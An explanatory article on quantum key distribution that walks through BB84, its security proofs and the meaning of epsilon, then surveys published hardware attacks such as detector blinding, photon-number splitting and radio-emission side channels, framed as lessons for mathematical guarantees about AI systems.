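# What the breaking of provably secure quantum cryptography implies for guarantees about AI systems

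## What does a security proof for quantum key distribution promise?

Quantum key distribution (QKD) lets two parties agree on a secret key by sending light whose quantum states an eavesdropper cannot measure without causing errors. The key is a string of random bits, and whoever holds it can encrypt and decrypt messages. Charles Bennett and Gilles Brassard published the first QKD protocol, BB84, in 1984, and it remains the most used. At least three companies were already selling QKD devices when the review *The Security of Practical Quantum Key Distribution* appeared in 2008.

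Most of the cryptography that protects internet traffic assumes that certain computations, such as factoring very large numbers, can't be done quickly. QKD needs no such assumption. Michael Nielsen, in *What's wrong with those quantum cryptosystems?*, a blog post from the early years of commercial QKD, described its security as "guaranteed by the laws of nature". Portmann and Renner (2021), in *Security in quantum cryptography*, write that it "relies entirely on the laws of quantum mechanics". Both qualify the claim. Nielsen thought it fairly likely that somebody would buy a commercial system, take it apart, note every way it differed from the theory, and find a way to break it. Portmann and Renner report that real devices often fail to meet the assumptions behind the proofs. From 2007 on, researchers did break real QKD systems, some of them commercial, mostly by exploiting differences between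 the devices and the model in the proof rather than errors in the mathematics.

Researchers now propose mathematical guarantees for AI systems too. As in QKD, such a guarantee combines a theorem about a model with a separate claim that the real system matches the model. QKD provides nearly two decades of evidence about what happens when attackers target the second claim, but applying that evidence to AI is an inference that needs its own argument.

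### How BB84 works

By convention, the sender is Alice, the receiver is Bob and the eavesdropper is Eve. Alice and Bob are connected by a quantum channel, such as an optical fibre, and a classical channel, such as the internet. Eve can do anything to the light in the quantum channel. She can also read every message on the classical channel, but she cannot alter or forge one.

In the original version, each bit travels as the polarisation of a single photon, the direction in which its light oscillates. Alice can use either of two codes, or bases. In the rectilinear basis, a horizontal photon stands for 0 and a vertical one for 1. In the diagonal basis, a photon at 45 degrees stands for 0 and one at 135 degrees for 1. If Bob measures in the basis that Alice used, he gets her bit. If he measures in the other basis, he gets 0 or 1 at random, and the photon's new polarisation keeps no trace of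 the old one. Eve cannot copy the photon and measure the copies instead, because quantum mechanics rules out perfect copying of an unknown state.

The protocol then runs as follows.

1. Alice generates a random string of bits and, for each bit, a random choice of basis.
2. She sends one photon per bit, with the polarisation that the bit and the basis dictate.
3. Bob picks a basis at random for each photon that arrives, measures, and writes down the result. He misses many photons, because fibres lose light and detectors are imperfect.
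4. Once Bob has measured, he and Alice announce their bases on the classical channel, though not their bits, and discard every photon for which the bases differ. This step is sifting, and it leaves about half of the detected photons.
5. They compare a random sample of the sifted bits in public. The share on which they disagree is the error rate, Q. They throw the sample away, and if Q is too high they abort.
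6. For the remaining bits, Alice sends Bob enough extra information to correct his errors. Eve reads this too, so Alice and Bob must count it as leaked.
7. Both apply the same randomly chosen hash function, which compresses their string into a shorter one. This is privacy amplification, and its output is the final key.

The following made-up run of eight photons shows the first four steps, with R for rectilinear and D for diagonal.

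| Photon | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's bit | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Alice's basis | R | D | R | D | R | R | D | D |
| Bob's basis | R | R | R | D | D | R | D | R |
| Bob's result | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Sifted key | 1 | – | 0 | 1 | – | 0 | 1 | – |

The order of events matters because if Eve knew the bases while the photons were still in flight, she could measure each one correctly and leave no trace.

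Privacy amplification is the least intuitive step, but a small example shows why it works. Suppose Alice and Bob share two random bits and Eve knows one of them. If they replace the two bits with a single bit that is 0 if they match and 1 if they differ, Eve knows nothing about the new bit. Hashing does the same with longer strings, producing a shorter but more secret key. The 1984 paper, reissued as *Quantum cryptography* (Bennett and Brassard, 2020), doesn't include this step. In that protocol, Alice and Bob compare perhaps a third of their sifted bits and, if all of those agree, use the rest directly as the key. Bennett, Brassard and Jean-Marc Robert added privacy amplification in 1988.

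Alice and Bob must also authenticate their messages on the classical channel. Otherwise, Eve could impersonate Bob to Alice and Alice to Bob, follow the protocol with each of them, and end up sharing a key with each without causing suspicious errors. Bennett and Brassard already had a remedy, in which Alice and Bob start with a short secret key and use it to attach a tag to each message. Anyone who doesn't know the key has only a small chance of producing a valid tag. Tagging uses up key bits, but new ones from the quantum channel can replace them. QKD therefore turns a short shared secret into a long one, but can't create a secret between complete strangers.

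### An attack that the protocol catches

The simplest attack is to intercept and resend. Eve stops each photon, measures it in a basis she picks at random, and sends Bob a new photon in the state she found.

Sifting keeps only the photons for which Alice and Bob used the same basis. Eve guesses that basis correctly half the time, in which case she learns the bit and passes on an undamaged photon. When she guesses wrong, her result is useless and she sends Bob a photon in the wrong basis, so his result is random and he gets the wrong bit half the time. The error rate in the sifted key is therefore 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, or 25%.

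Each bit that Alice and Bob compare therefore has a 3/4 chance of matching despite the attack. If they compare 50 bits, the chance that all 50 match is (3/4)^50, about 6 in 10 million.

A more careful Eve would intercept only some of the photons. If she intercepts a share p of them, she causes an error rate of p/4 and learns p/2 of the sifted bits. If p is 12%, for instance, the error rate is 3% and Eve knows 6% of the bits. A sample of 50 bits would then show no errors about 22% of the time. Real equipment also produces errors when nobody is eavesdropping, so Alice and Bob cannot simply abort at the first disagreement. Instead, they attribute every error to Eve, calculate the most she could know at that error rate, and shorten the key accordingly.

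It is hard to establish the most Eve could know. She might let each photon interact with a small quantum system of her own, store all of those systems, wait until Alice has announced the bases, and only then measure everything together. Portmann and Renner point out that there are infinitely many possible strategies, so no set of experiments could show that all of them fail. Only a proof can do that. Dominic Mayers gave the first proof that BB84 is secure against every attack that physics allows, more than a decade after the protocol was published.

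### From the error rate to the length of the key

The best-known proof dates from 2000. Shor and Preskill, in *Simple Proof of Security of the BB84 Quantum Key Distribution Protocol*, found that, for very long runs, each sifted bit yields

r = 1 − 2h(Q)

bits of secret key. Here h is the binary entropy, h(Q) = −Q log₂ Q − (1 − Q) log₂(1 − Q), which measures the uncertainty in a yes-or-no event of probability Q. It is 0 when Q is 0 and 1 when Q is one half. At an error rate of 3%, h is about 0.19 and r is about 0.61, so a million sifted bits give some 610,000 bits of key. The rate falls to zero near 11%.

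The factor of two arises because the proof corrects two kinds of error. Shor and Preskill started with a different protocol, in which Alice and Bob share pairs of entangled particles. A bit flip makes their results disagree in one basis, and a phase flip makes them disagree in the other. A quantum error-correcting code can repair both, using up a fraction h(Q) of the pairs for each. The repaired pairs are almost perfect, and a perfectly entangled pair has no correlation with anything outside it, including whatever Eve holds. Shor and Preskill then changed this protocol in stages into BB84 and showed that no stage gave Eve anything new. In BB84, the repair of bit flips becomes ordinary error correction and the repair of phase flips becomes privacy amplification.

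To protect against every attack, Alice and Bob must discard more of their key than they would to protect against one known attack. If they knew that Eve could only intercept and resend, an error rate of 3% would mean that she knew 6% of the bits. Under the general proof, they must remove 19% for Eve's possible knowledge and another 19% for error correction. According to the 2008 review, they could still produce a secure key at error rates up to about 17% if intercept-and-resend were the only possible attack, whereas Shor and Preskill's proof guarantees one only up to 11%.

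### What epsilon means

No real protocol gives a perfect key. Eve might guess it, or a lucky sample might hide her attack. Modern proofs therefore bound the distance between the real key and an ideal one, which is uniformly random, identical for Alice and Bob, and independent of everything Eve has. Tupkary, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Security proofs for practical QKD*, give the standard definition, which for the secrecy of the key reads

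Pr[accept] × D(ρ_KE, ω_K ⊗ ρ_E) ≤ ε.

In this formula, ρ_KE is the joint quantum state of the real key and Eve's system when the protocol accepts, ω_K is a uniformly random key, and ρ_E is Eve's system on its own. D is the trace distance, which runs from 0 for identical states to 1 for states that a measurement can tell apart with certainty. If someone receives either the real situation or the ideal one, each with probability one half, the best possible measurement identifies which one it is with probability 1/2 + D/2. At D = 10⁻¹⁰, this is almost no better than guessing, and no amount of computing power can improve it. A similar bound limits the chance that Alice and Bob accept keys that differ, and the two bounds add up to the epsilon of the whole protocol.

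Portmann and Renner interpret ε as the maximum probability that something goes wrong in a run. *Fundamental And Practical Problems of QKD Security* (2011) sets out a minority objection that ε is not a failure probability at all. ε does not measure how bad a failure is. A protocol that leaks the entire key to Eve with probability ε can have the same rating as one that leaks a single bit with the same probability.

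Because of the factor Pr[accept], a small epsilon means that the protocol will very rarely accept a bad key. It does not mean that an accepted key is almost certainly safe whatever Eve did. In the full intercept-and-resend attack with 50 compared bits, the test passes in 6 runs out of 10 million, and in every one of those runs Eve knows about half of the sifted bits.

Before researchers settled on this definition, their proofs bounded the "accessible information", meaning how much Eve could learn about the key by measuring her system. In 2007 Robert König and colleagues constructed a case in which that quantity is exponentially small, yet Eve could work out the last bit of the key exactly once she learned all the others. This matters in practice because Eve may already know part of a message and so recover the matching part of the key. The trace-distance definition excludes such cases. It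 is also composable, which means that the key stays safe when Alice and Bob use it inside another protocol, and that the epsilons of the parts add.

The values of ε also add up over time. If a link makes a new key every second, each with ε = 10⁻¹⁰, it makes about 31.5 million keys a year. The bound on the chance of at least one failure is then about 0.3% after a year and 3% after ten, which may be too high for a bank. Portmann and Renner give the example of ε = 10⁻¹⁸, at which a link could make a key every second for the lifetime of the universe and the sum would still be below 1. They also suggest halving ε every year, which keeps the total below twice the first year's figure however long the link runs.

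A smaller epsilon costs surprisingly little. Deng, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *FVQKD*, a proof of BB84's security that a computer has checked line by line, give a formula for runs of finite length, following earlier work by Marco Tomamichel and colleagues:

ℓ ≤ n(q − h(Q + μ)) − leak − log₂(2 / (ε_s² ε_c)).

Here ℓ is the length of the final key, n the number of sifted bits that go into it, Q the highest error rate that Alice and Bob will accept, and "leak" the number of bits they reveal during error correction. The quantity q measures how different the two bases are and equals 1 for ideal equipment. The allowances for imperfect secrecy and for mismatched keys are ε_s and ε_c. The margin μ = √[(n + k)(k + 1)/(nk²) × ln(2/ε_s)] covers the risk that the k test bits were unrepresentative, and it shrinks roughly as 1/√k.

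With a million key bits, 100,000 test bits, Q at 3%, error correction at its theoretical best, and both epsilons at 10⁻¹⁰, the formula gives about 536,000 bits, compared with 611,000 at the rate for an infinitely long run. Cutting both epsilons by a factor of 100 million, to 10⁻¹⁸, lowers the result only to about 513,000. Short runs lose a much larger share of their key. With 5,000 key bits, 5,000 test bits and both epsilons back at 10⁻¹⁰, fewer than 1,200 bits remain.

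*Defining Security in Quantum Key Distribution* (2025) compares choosing epsilon to designing bridges and nuclear reactors, where engineers set the acceptable probability of failure by how much harm a failure would do. *Reply to recent scepticism about the foundations of quantum cryptography* (2012) offers a simpler rule, that it is generally enough for epsilon to be smaller than the chance of a breach from some other cause, such as a hardware fault that leaks the key. This rule is sensible, but it means that the larger risk is one epsilon does not include. If the equipment has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking its key, the system's real risk is about one in a thousand, even with an epsilon of 10⁻¹⁸.

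### The form of the theorem

Every security proof for QKD shows that if certain assumptions about the devices and the attacker are true, then a particular protocol has a particular security property. Tupkary and colleagues ask that a complete proof specify the assumptions, the protocol and the security property exactly. They found no single publication that did so for a practical version of BB84 and also met their other criteria, though newer proofs that attempt it appeared after their review. Their review deals only with proving the theorem for a mathematical model of the equipment. They treat building that model and checking that it reflects the real equipment closely enough as a separate task.

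The older literature often uses the unfortunate phrase "unconditional security". The 2008 review explains that it means security with no limit on Eve's computing power or technical skill, and warns against reading it as "absolute security", which does not exist. The conditions vary a little from proof to proof, but the standard ones are these.

- Alice's and Bob's laboratories are closed. Eve can tamper with the light in the channel and read the classical messages, but she has no other way to learn their settings or their bits. Any path that breaks this rule is a side channel.
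- The source does what the model describes. Shor and Preskill needed a source of perfect single photons. They said so themselves, and added that most experimental systems used weak laser pulses, which no proof known at the time covered.
- The detectors do what the model describes. Mizutani, Sasaki and Kato (2025), in *Protocol-level description and self-contained security proof of decoy-state BB84 QKD protocol*, whose proof does cover laser pulses, assume that all of Bob's detectors perform identically. Two numbers describe each detector, its efficiency and its rate of false clicks, and neither may change from one round to the next.
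- The random choices are truly random. If Eve can predict the bases, the protocol protects nothing.
- The classical messages are authentic.

All of these rest on the assumption that quantum mechanics is correct and that Eve must obey it. Portmann and Renner regard this assumption as widely accepted and think that disproving it would be a major breakthrough in physics.

Most security proofs assume that every classical message arrives unaltered. Real authentication doesn't guarantee this, because Eve can block or damage a message so that the recipient rejects it. One party may then abort while the other continues, believing that they share a key. Tupkary (2026), in *Rigorous Security Proofs for Practical Quantum Key Distribution*, calls the usual assumption generally unrealistic and shows that a small change to the protocol extends existing proofs to real authentication. Tupkary also states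 that the guarantee applies to the mathematical model and "does not automatically extend to imperfect physical implementations", which is equally true of conventional cryptography.

Checking a proof by computer does not remove these conditions. Deng and colleagues list six for their own proof, two of which, like those above, concern the detectors and the classical channel. One condition is that the devices have no side channels, so the proof does not cover attacks such as detector blinding, in which Eve shines bright light into Bob's detectors.

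## How did bright light take control of commercial systems?

In *Hacking commercial quantum cryptography systems by tailored bright illumination*, Lydersen, Wiechers and colleagues (2010) showed that an eavesdropper could control the detectors in two commercial QKD systems, ID Quantique's Clavis2 and MagiQ Technologies' QPN 5505, by sending bright light down the fibre. They reported that an eavesdropper with this control could acquire the full secret key without leaving a trace. Their method, detector blinding, exploits the way a single-photon detector behaves in bright light.

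### How a photon becomes a click

Most QKD receivers of the time detected photons with avalanche photodiodes. An avalanche photodiode is a piece of semiconductor with a voltage across it in the direction that normally blocks current. When the semiconductor absorbs a photon, an electron comes free, and the voltage accelerates that electron so that it knocks others loose. The result depends on whether the voltage is above or below a value called the breakdown voltage.

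Above the breakdown voltage, the avalanche sustains itself, so a single photon produces a large current. Physicists call this Geiger mode. A circuit called a comparator registers a "click" whenever the current exceeds a fixed threshold. The detector then briefly lowers the voltage to stop the avalanche, and resets.

Below breakdown, in linear mode, the avalanche dies out by itself and the current is proportional to the power of the light. One photon produces far too little current to reach the threshold, so the detector is blind to single photons. It also stops making occasional false clicks in the dark. But a strong enough flash still raises the current above the threshold, and the comparator registers a click as before. In Physics World's *Hackers steal quantum code* (2011), the physicist Vadim Makarov, who began this line of work, compares the detectors to human eyes, which can almost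 pick out single photons at night but are flooded with light by day.

*Countering detector manipulation attacks in quantum communication through detector self-testing* (Shen and Kurtsiefer, 2022) describes how a typical detector responds as light gets brighter. Up to about a trillionth of a watt, or some 6.5 million photons a second at the wavelength used in the paper, its clicks can identify single photons. Above that power it saturates, and in still brighter light it stops clicking. Very bright, short pulses can then produce signals indistinguishable from its normal response to a photon.

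### The first detectors to fail

In *Controlling passively-quenched single photon detectors by bright light*, Makarov (2007) started with the simplest kind of detector, in which the voltage takes about a microsecond to recover after each avalanche. Under steady light, new photons keep setting off small avalanches before the voltage has fully recovered. These avalanches are too weak to trigger the comparator, but they pull the voltage down again, so the detector stays blind while the light is on. Less than a billionth of a watt was enough to blind it. Makarov could then make a chosen detector click by briefly interrupting the light reaching it. This method worked on all three models that Makarov tested.

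Makarov also reviewed 28 published QKD experiments that used this type of detector or a closely related one. None seemed to include a deliberate countermeasure against bright light, and Makarov knew of no detector on the market whose behaviour under bright light was guaranteed.

This particular weakness did not affect the commercial systems of the day, because they used gated detectors. The voltage across a gated detector stays below breakdown most of the time and rises above it only for short windows when a photon is due. In Clavis2, the window lasts 2.8 billionths of a second and recurs every 200 billionths.

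A third design, active quenching, uses a dedicated circuit to stop each avalanche. In *Controlling an actively-quenched single photon detector with bright light* (2008), Sauge, Lydersen and colleagues took control of a widely used commercial module of this type. The final version, from 2011, describes three separate ways bright light blinded that one model: overloading an amplifier, overloading a power converter, and overheating the photodiode.

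### Clavis2 and QPN 5505

Gating did not protect against a different form of blinding. Continuous bright light makes a current flow through the photodiode. In Clavis2, that current also passed through a resistor in the voltage supply, which lowered the voltage across the photodiode so much that the gates no longer raised it above breakdown.

*Thermal blinding of gated detectors in quantum cryptography* (2010), a follow-up paper by the same team, showed that the detectors could be blinded with the resistor bypassed. The team did this by heating them, since a warmer photodiode has a higher breakdown voltage. In one version of this attack, the system's temperature sensor read −49.5 °C while the detectors were blind, compared with the normal −50 °C.

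Once Bob's detectors are blind, Eve can carry out a modified version of the intercept-and-resend attack.

1. She stops each photon from Alice and measures it with a copy of Bob's receiver, in a basis she picks at random.
2. She sends Bob a bright pulse, rather than a single photon, that carries the basis and the bit she found.
3. If Bob has picked the same basis, his optics send the whole pulse to one detector, the one for Eve's bit, and it clicks.
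4. If Bob has picked the other basis, his optics split the pulse equally between his two detectors. Neither half is strong enough to cause a click, so Bob records nothing.

Step 4 hides Eve. In the ordinary attack, she resends single photons, which cannot split, so a photon sent in the wrong basis lands in one of Bob's detectors at random and often causes an error that could reveal her. When she sends a bright pulse in the wrong basis, it splits between the detectors, and Bob records no detection instead of an error.

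For this to work perfectly, Bob's detectors have to be reasonably well matched. Each has a power at or below which it never clicks, a higher power at or above which it always clicks, and a range between them where it sometimes does. Eve needs a pulse that always sets off either detector at full strength and never sets off either at half strength. Such a pulse exists if

max(P_always) < 2 × min(P_never),

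where the maximum and minimum run over Bob's detectors. In the blinded Clavis2, Lydersen and colleagues measured never-click thresholds of 647 and 697 microwatts and always-click thresholds of 808 and 932 microwatts. Twice 647 is 1,294, which is well above 932, so the condition holds with room to spare. A pulse of 1,000 microwatts, for example, sets off either detector when it arrives whole. When it splits, each detector receives 500 microwatts and stays silent.

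### Why Alice and Bob notice nothing

A commenter on Schneier on Security's *Successful Attack Against a Quantum Cryptography System* (2010) objected that Eve still guesses Alice's basis wrong half the time, and asked why Alice and Bob don't then find that only about 75% of their bits match.

Bob gets a click only when his basis matches Eve's. In sifting, he and Alice discard every click for which their own bases differ. In the remaining rounds, all three used the same basis, so Eve measured Alice's photon correctly and passed the right bit to Bob. The only errors left are those that noise would have caused anyway, though they now occur in Eve's receiver rather than Bob's.

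Half of Eve's pulses produce no click, but Bob expects to lose most of Alice's photons anyway, so Eve can hide the missing clicks among those losses. Suppose that Alice sends a million photons through 50 km of fibre, which lets about a tenth of them through, and that Bob's detectors register a tenth of those that arrive. Bob normally gets 10,000 clicks. If Eve sets up next to Alice with the same kind of detectors, she avoids the loss in the fibre and registers 100,000 photons. Half of her pulses would make Bob's detectors click, giving him 50,000 clicks, so she has to hold most of them back to match his usual count. With equal detectors, Eve produces too few clicks only if the line normally delivers more than half of the light, which in standard fibre means a line shorter than about 15 km.

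Eve also listens to the classical channel, so she can apply the same error correction and hash function as Bob to her copy of his string and get the same key. Privacy amplification doesn't prevent this, because it protects against an eavesdropper who knows only part of the string, and Eve knows all of it.

According to *Thermal blinding of gated detectors in quantum cryptography*, earlier attacks on QKD equipment were impractical, gave Eve only a marginal advantage or caused many errors. Blinding gave her the whole string with no additional errors. But the 2010 experiments on the two commercial systems demonstrated only control of the detectors. Lydersen and colleagues described how to build the rest of the eavesdropper but did not run one on a working commercial link. Sauge and colleagues acknowledge that controlling a detector is not, strictly speaking, the same as hacking a QKD system.

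### A complete eavesdropper

Gerhardt, Liu and colleagues (2010), in *Full-field implementation of a perfect eavesdropper on a quantum cryptography system*, carried out the full attack on a research link at the National University of Singapore. They inserted an eavesdropper, Eve, into a 290-metre fibre that ran through four campus buildings. The team, which included some of the people who had built the link, left its hardware, software and settings unchanged and assumed that Eve knew all of them. That assumption is standard in cryptography, where a system is supposed to stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key.

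The link used a protocol related to BB84 in which a source produces entangled pairs of photons. Alice measures one photon of each pair and Bob the other, and they sift, correct and hash the results much as in BB84. Bob had four detectors, two for each basis. A half-transparent mirror, rather than Bob, determined the basis by sending each photon at random towards one pair or the other.

This arrangement made Eve's task easier. The mirror sends part of a bright pulse each way, and Eve could set the pulse's power so that only the intended detector received enough light to click. She therefore chose Bob's basis as well as his bit and no longer lost half of her pulses, which is why the attack worked over such a short line.

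In a five-minute test of her control, Eve sent Bob 8,736,719 pulses. Of these, 99.75% caused a click, and none caused a click in the wrong detector. Bob publicly announces the time of every click, so Eve could delete from her record the few pulses that caused none.

The team then ran QKD sessions over a few hours, some with Eve in the line and some without. The error rate in a typical eavesdropped session was 5–6%, which was normal for this link, and she could not be detected from the key rates either. In all four eavesdropped sessions, Eve's sifted key was identical to Bob's. One five-minute session gave a sifted key of 393,323 bits, which error correction and privacy amplification shortened to a final key of 218,462 bits. Gerhardt and colleagues report comparing the sifted keys, but the final key can be computed from Bob's sifted key and the public messages, so Eve obtained all of the final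 key too.

In the experiment, one of Bob's four detectors needed much stronger pulses than the others. This violated the threshold condition, so the simplest version of the attack did not work. After a first adjustment, Eve could set off the right detector at least 96.2% of the time and a wrong one less than 0.005% of the time. That would have left her with slightly less than the full sifted key and some extra work to do. A further refinement eliminated the wrong clicks, so the mismatched detectors made the attack harder but did not make the link safe.

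Eve left one physical trace, a delay of 212 nanoseconds, but the protocol did not check for it. Alice and Bob synchronised their clocks using the photons themselves, so the delay had no effect.

### The assumption that failed

Security proofs assume that each click represents a genuine quantum measurement, as *From Fundamental Dynamics to Applied Cryptography* (2026), a thesis on QKD, puts it. The usual detector model has a fixed efficiency and a fixed rate of false clicks, and no choice of these two numbers describes a blinded detector. Its efficiency for single photons is zero, but it clicks when Eve sends enough light.

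The argument from errors to secrecy rests on this assumption. If Bob's detectors respond only to the power of a classical pulse, the error rate contains no information about Eve. At an error rate of 5%, Shor and Preskill's formula still gives about 0.43 bits of secret key for each sifted bit, but the correct number in the Singapore sessions was zero.

The theorem did not apply to these devices, so the attack does not contradict it. Sauge and colleagues write that a detector vulnerable to this attack "is not within the device model of any security proof".

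Alice and Bob probably could not have discovered the problem by running the protocol more carefully, either. BB84 tests the channel but assumes that the detectors work properly, and Eve can send them any light she chooses because Bob has to let light in from the fibre. The blindness was already documented. According to the data sheet of the module that Sauge and colleagues tested, intense light reduces its count rate to zero. For most uses of a photon counter, that is only a reason to keep the light low. It becomes a security problem when an adversary controls the light and the blinded detector can still click.

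By December 2010, the researchers had blinded and controlled every avalanche-photodiode detector they had examined thoroughly, according to *Reply to "Avoiding the Detector Blinding Attack on Quantum Cryptography"* (2010). Similar attacks later worked on superconducting nanowire detectors, which sense single photons in a different way. Shen and Kurtsiefer call this family of attacks perhaps the most critical vulnerability of QKD systems. *Experimental demonstration of a coherent detector blinding attack* (2026) reports blinding a complete receiver for continuous-variable QKD, which measures the amplitude of light waves instead of counting photons. Alice and Bob would normally detect Eve by the extra noise her attack adds, but the blinding light could hide the noise that a simulated attack would add.

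### Disclosure and reaction

Makarov told both companies the details before publication so that they could prepare patches. In *Hackers blind quantum cryptographers*, a *Nature* news report, Merali (2010) writes that Makarov needed only about two months to develop a working attack once the systems were in the laboratory. Both companies welcomed the work. Grégoire Ribordy, the chief executive of ID Quantique, called the attack far more practical than any earlier one.

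Ribordy and MagiQ's research director, Anton Zavriyev, also stressed that the systems their companies sold for security had extra layers of protection that the versions sold to universities lacked. ID Quantique's full commercial product used conventional cryptography as a safety net. That matters for the risk to customers, but it does little to support the quantum guarantee. If Eve has the quantum key and only the conventional layer keeps her out, the system's security depends on the kind of assumption that QKD was meant to avoid.

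Lydersen and colleagues saw this kind of hacking as a sign that QKD had matured rather than failed, and Makarov told Physics World that all security technologies go through such a phase. The Singapore group, based at the Centre for Quantum Technologies (CQT), had invited scrutiny well before the attack. They took their system to a hacker congress in Berlin in 2007 and helped exhibit it at two more in Las Vegas in 2008 (CQT, 2011).

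The comparison with conventional cryptography is partly fair, since people also gain confidence in those systems by trying and failing to break them. But that confidence comes from experience, while QKD's selling point was that its security came from a proof. For Gerhardt and colleagues, closing this loophole was the easier part, and the harder question was what other gaps between the theory and the equipment remained unnoticed.

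## Which other assumptions about the devices turned out false?

*Energy-time attack on detectors in quantum key distribution* (Zaitsev, Bizin and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers have found about one new attack on QKD hardware a year since 2000. Detector blinding exploits a false assumption about the receiver. Other attacks exploit false assumptions about the light source, the laboratory walls and the timing of the detectors, and one exploits the assumption that a device doesn't change after it is tested.

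*Cybersecurity of Quantum Key Distribution Implementations* (Alfassi, Gelles and colleagues, 2026) describes such attacks with three terms from computer security. The attack surface is the set of points where an attacker can enter a system, affect it or get data out of it. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets the attacker use the system in a way its designer did not intend. An exploit is a way to take advantage of a vulnerability. In detector blinding, the fibre input is part of the attack surface, the detector's response to bright light is the vulnerability, and the fake pulses that Eve sends are the exploit.

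Eve can't use a vulnerability to get the key until she has an exploit, which can be hard to build. But *Implementation security in quantum key distribution* (2023) stresses that a proof's assumptions must hold exactly. A vulnerability alone can therefore leave Alice and Bob without a proof that their key is secure, even if nobody has stolen it.

### The equipment gives out more than the model says

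The earliest example is the first QKD machine, which Bennett, Brassard and three colleagues used in late October 1989 to send a secret key across 32.5 centimetres. Brassard (2005) recalls in *Brief History of Quantum Cryptography* that the machine set each photon's polarisation with devices that needed about a thousand volts, and that the power supply's noise changed with the voltage. People in the room could hear the difference between a 0 and a 1, so an eavesdropper there could have learned the key by listening.

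Nobody relied on this machine for secrecy, but many later systems have the same weakness. The electronics that prepare each photon also carry its bit, and the protocol protects only the photon. An eavesdropper who listens to the electronics doesn't disturb the photons, so she causes no errors for Alice and Bob to find.

**Pulses with more than one photon.** The weak laser pulses of most experiments contained far less than one photon on average. The number of photons in such a pulse is random. If the mean is m, the probability of n photons is

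pₙ = e^(−m) mⁿ / n!,

which is the Poisson distribution. At a mean of 0.1, which was a common choice, 90.5% of pulses are empty, 9.05% contain one photon and 0.47% contain more than one. Empty pulses carry no bit. Of the others, 0.47 out of 9.52, or about 5%, contain more than one photon. In general the share is roughly half the mean, as Rosenberg notes in *Long-Distance Decoy-State Quantum Key Distribution in Optical Fiber*.

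All the photons in a pulse carry the same bit in the same basis. In a photon-number-splitting attack, Eve counts them without disturbing their polarisation, keeps one, and lets the others go on to Bob. Once Alice and Bob have announced their bases, she measures her photon in the right basis and learns the bit. The rule against copying an unknown quantum state doesn't prevent this, because Alice's device has already sent out copies.

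This alone would give Eve about 5% of the bits, which privacy amplification could deal with, but the light lost in the fibre makes her position much stronger. Suppose Alice sends a million pulses with a mean of 0.1 photons through 70 km of fibre, which lets about 4% of the photons through. About 4,000 pulses then reach Bob with a photon in them, fewer than the roughly 4,700 that Alice sent with more than one photon. Eve can block every single-photon pulse, keep one photon from each of 4,000 multi-photon pulses, and send the rest of their light to Bob over a lossless line. Bob receives as many pulses as he expects, with no extra errors, and Eve knows every bit.

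In *Security Aspects of Practical Quantum Cryptography*, Brassard, Lütkenhaus and colleagues turned this argument into a condition. A key can be secure only if the signals Bob detects outnumber the multi-photon pulses Alice sends. The condition is cautious because it assumes Eve can improve Bob's detectors as well as the fibre. Applying it to a published experiment, they found that a mean of 0.1 photons per pulse was insecure at any distance. Even if Eve could not influence the detectors, 21 km was too far for that equipment, which lost more light than in the example above. Cutting the mean to 0.0045 would have allowed at most about 24 km, and the key would have been generated very slowly. According to Alfassi and colleagues, photon-number splitting showed that every QKD experiment up to about 2000 was insecure.

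Bob can't detect Eve just by counting photons more carefully. *Quantum key distribution with realistic states* shows that, at typical intensities and losses, she can adjust the attack so that the photon numbers reaching Bob have the distribution he would expect without an eavesdropper.

The full photon-number-splitting attack is still only theoretical. Zaitsev and colleagues point out that Eve would need a memory for quantum states, a way to count photons without destroying them, and a lossless line, none of which is available yet. The attack still matters for QKD because QKD's security proofs are supposed to hold against any technology that physics allows.

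Decoy states closed this gap. Won-Young Hwang suggested that Alice send additional pulses of a different intensity as decoys, and Lo, Ma and Chen analyzed the method rigorously in *Decoy State Quantum Key Distribution*. Alice varies the intensity at random and announces afterwards which pulses were decoys. Eve cannot tell whether a two-photon pulse is a decoy or a signal, so she has to treat both alike.

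For pulses with mean m, the share that Bob detects is

Q = Y₀p₀ + Y₁p₁ + Y₂p₂ + …,

where Yₙ is the chance that Bob detects a pulse of n photons. Eve can change these chances, but they must be the same for signals and decoys. Each intensity therefore gives Alice and Bob another equation with the same unknowns, and from a few such equations they can bound how many of Bob's detections came from single photons.

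Suppose the signals have a mean of 0.5 photons per pulse and the decoys a mean of 0.1. On an honest line with high losses, Bob detects signals about five times as often as decoys. If Eve blocks all single photons and treats all other pulses alike, he detects only multi-photon pulses, which make up 9.0% of the signals and 0.47% of the decoys. He then detects signals about 19 times as often as decoys, so Alice and Bob know something is wrong.

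For the equipment of one published experiment, Lo and colleagues calculated that decoys raised the secure distance from about 30 km to more than 140 km. Alice could also use brighter pulses, with a mean of about 0.5 photons, on essentially the same hardware. The theorists replaced an assumption that lasers could not satisfy with a weaker one that they might. The new assumption is that signals and decoys have the same wavelength, timing and other properties, and differ only in intensity. Somebody still has to check that the device satisfies it.

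**Radio emissions.** Radio waves can leak information, as the noise of the 1989 power supply did. In *Electromagnetic Side-Channel Vulnerability in QKD Equipment*, Fujiwara, Fujii and colleagues (2026) measured the radio waves from a QKD prototype of a design NEC had developed for a network in Tokyo. Its housing had no protection against such emissions. With the door of its rack open, an antenna three metres away picked up signals that depended on the state the transmitter was preparing. The signal strength at the transmitter's clock frequency differed between the two bases, and at three times that frequency it differed between 0 and 1.

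The team then trained a simple classifier to recognise the four BB84 states from their emissions. It identified three of them correctly 73–77% of the time and the fourth 52% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The team did not extract a key, and Eve's task was easier than it would be in practice because the transmitter sent one state continuously. In normal operation, it picks a new state at random every 0.8 billionths of a second.

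Closing the door of the shielded rack weakened the emissions by 21 decibels on average, a factor of more than a hundred, and Fujiwara and colleagues consider the shield highly effective. But they could still see the peak at the clock frequency, one of the frequencies where they had found differences between states.

Bernstein (2018), in *Is the security of quantum cryptography guaranteed by the laws of physics?*, argues that the problem affects all QKD. Every proof assumes closed laboratories, but electronic circuits carry out Alice's and Bob's secret choices, and none of the proofs uses the equations of electromagnetism. An attacker with a large array of antennas could record the circuits' emissions now and analyse them years later. If that worked, it would refute the common claim that attacks on QKD must happen in real time.

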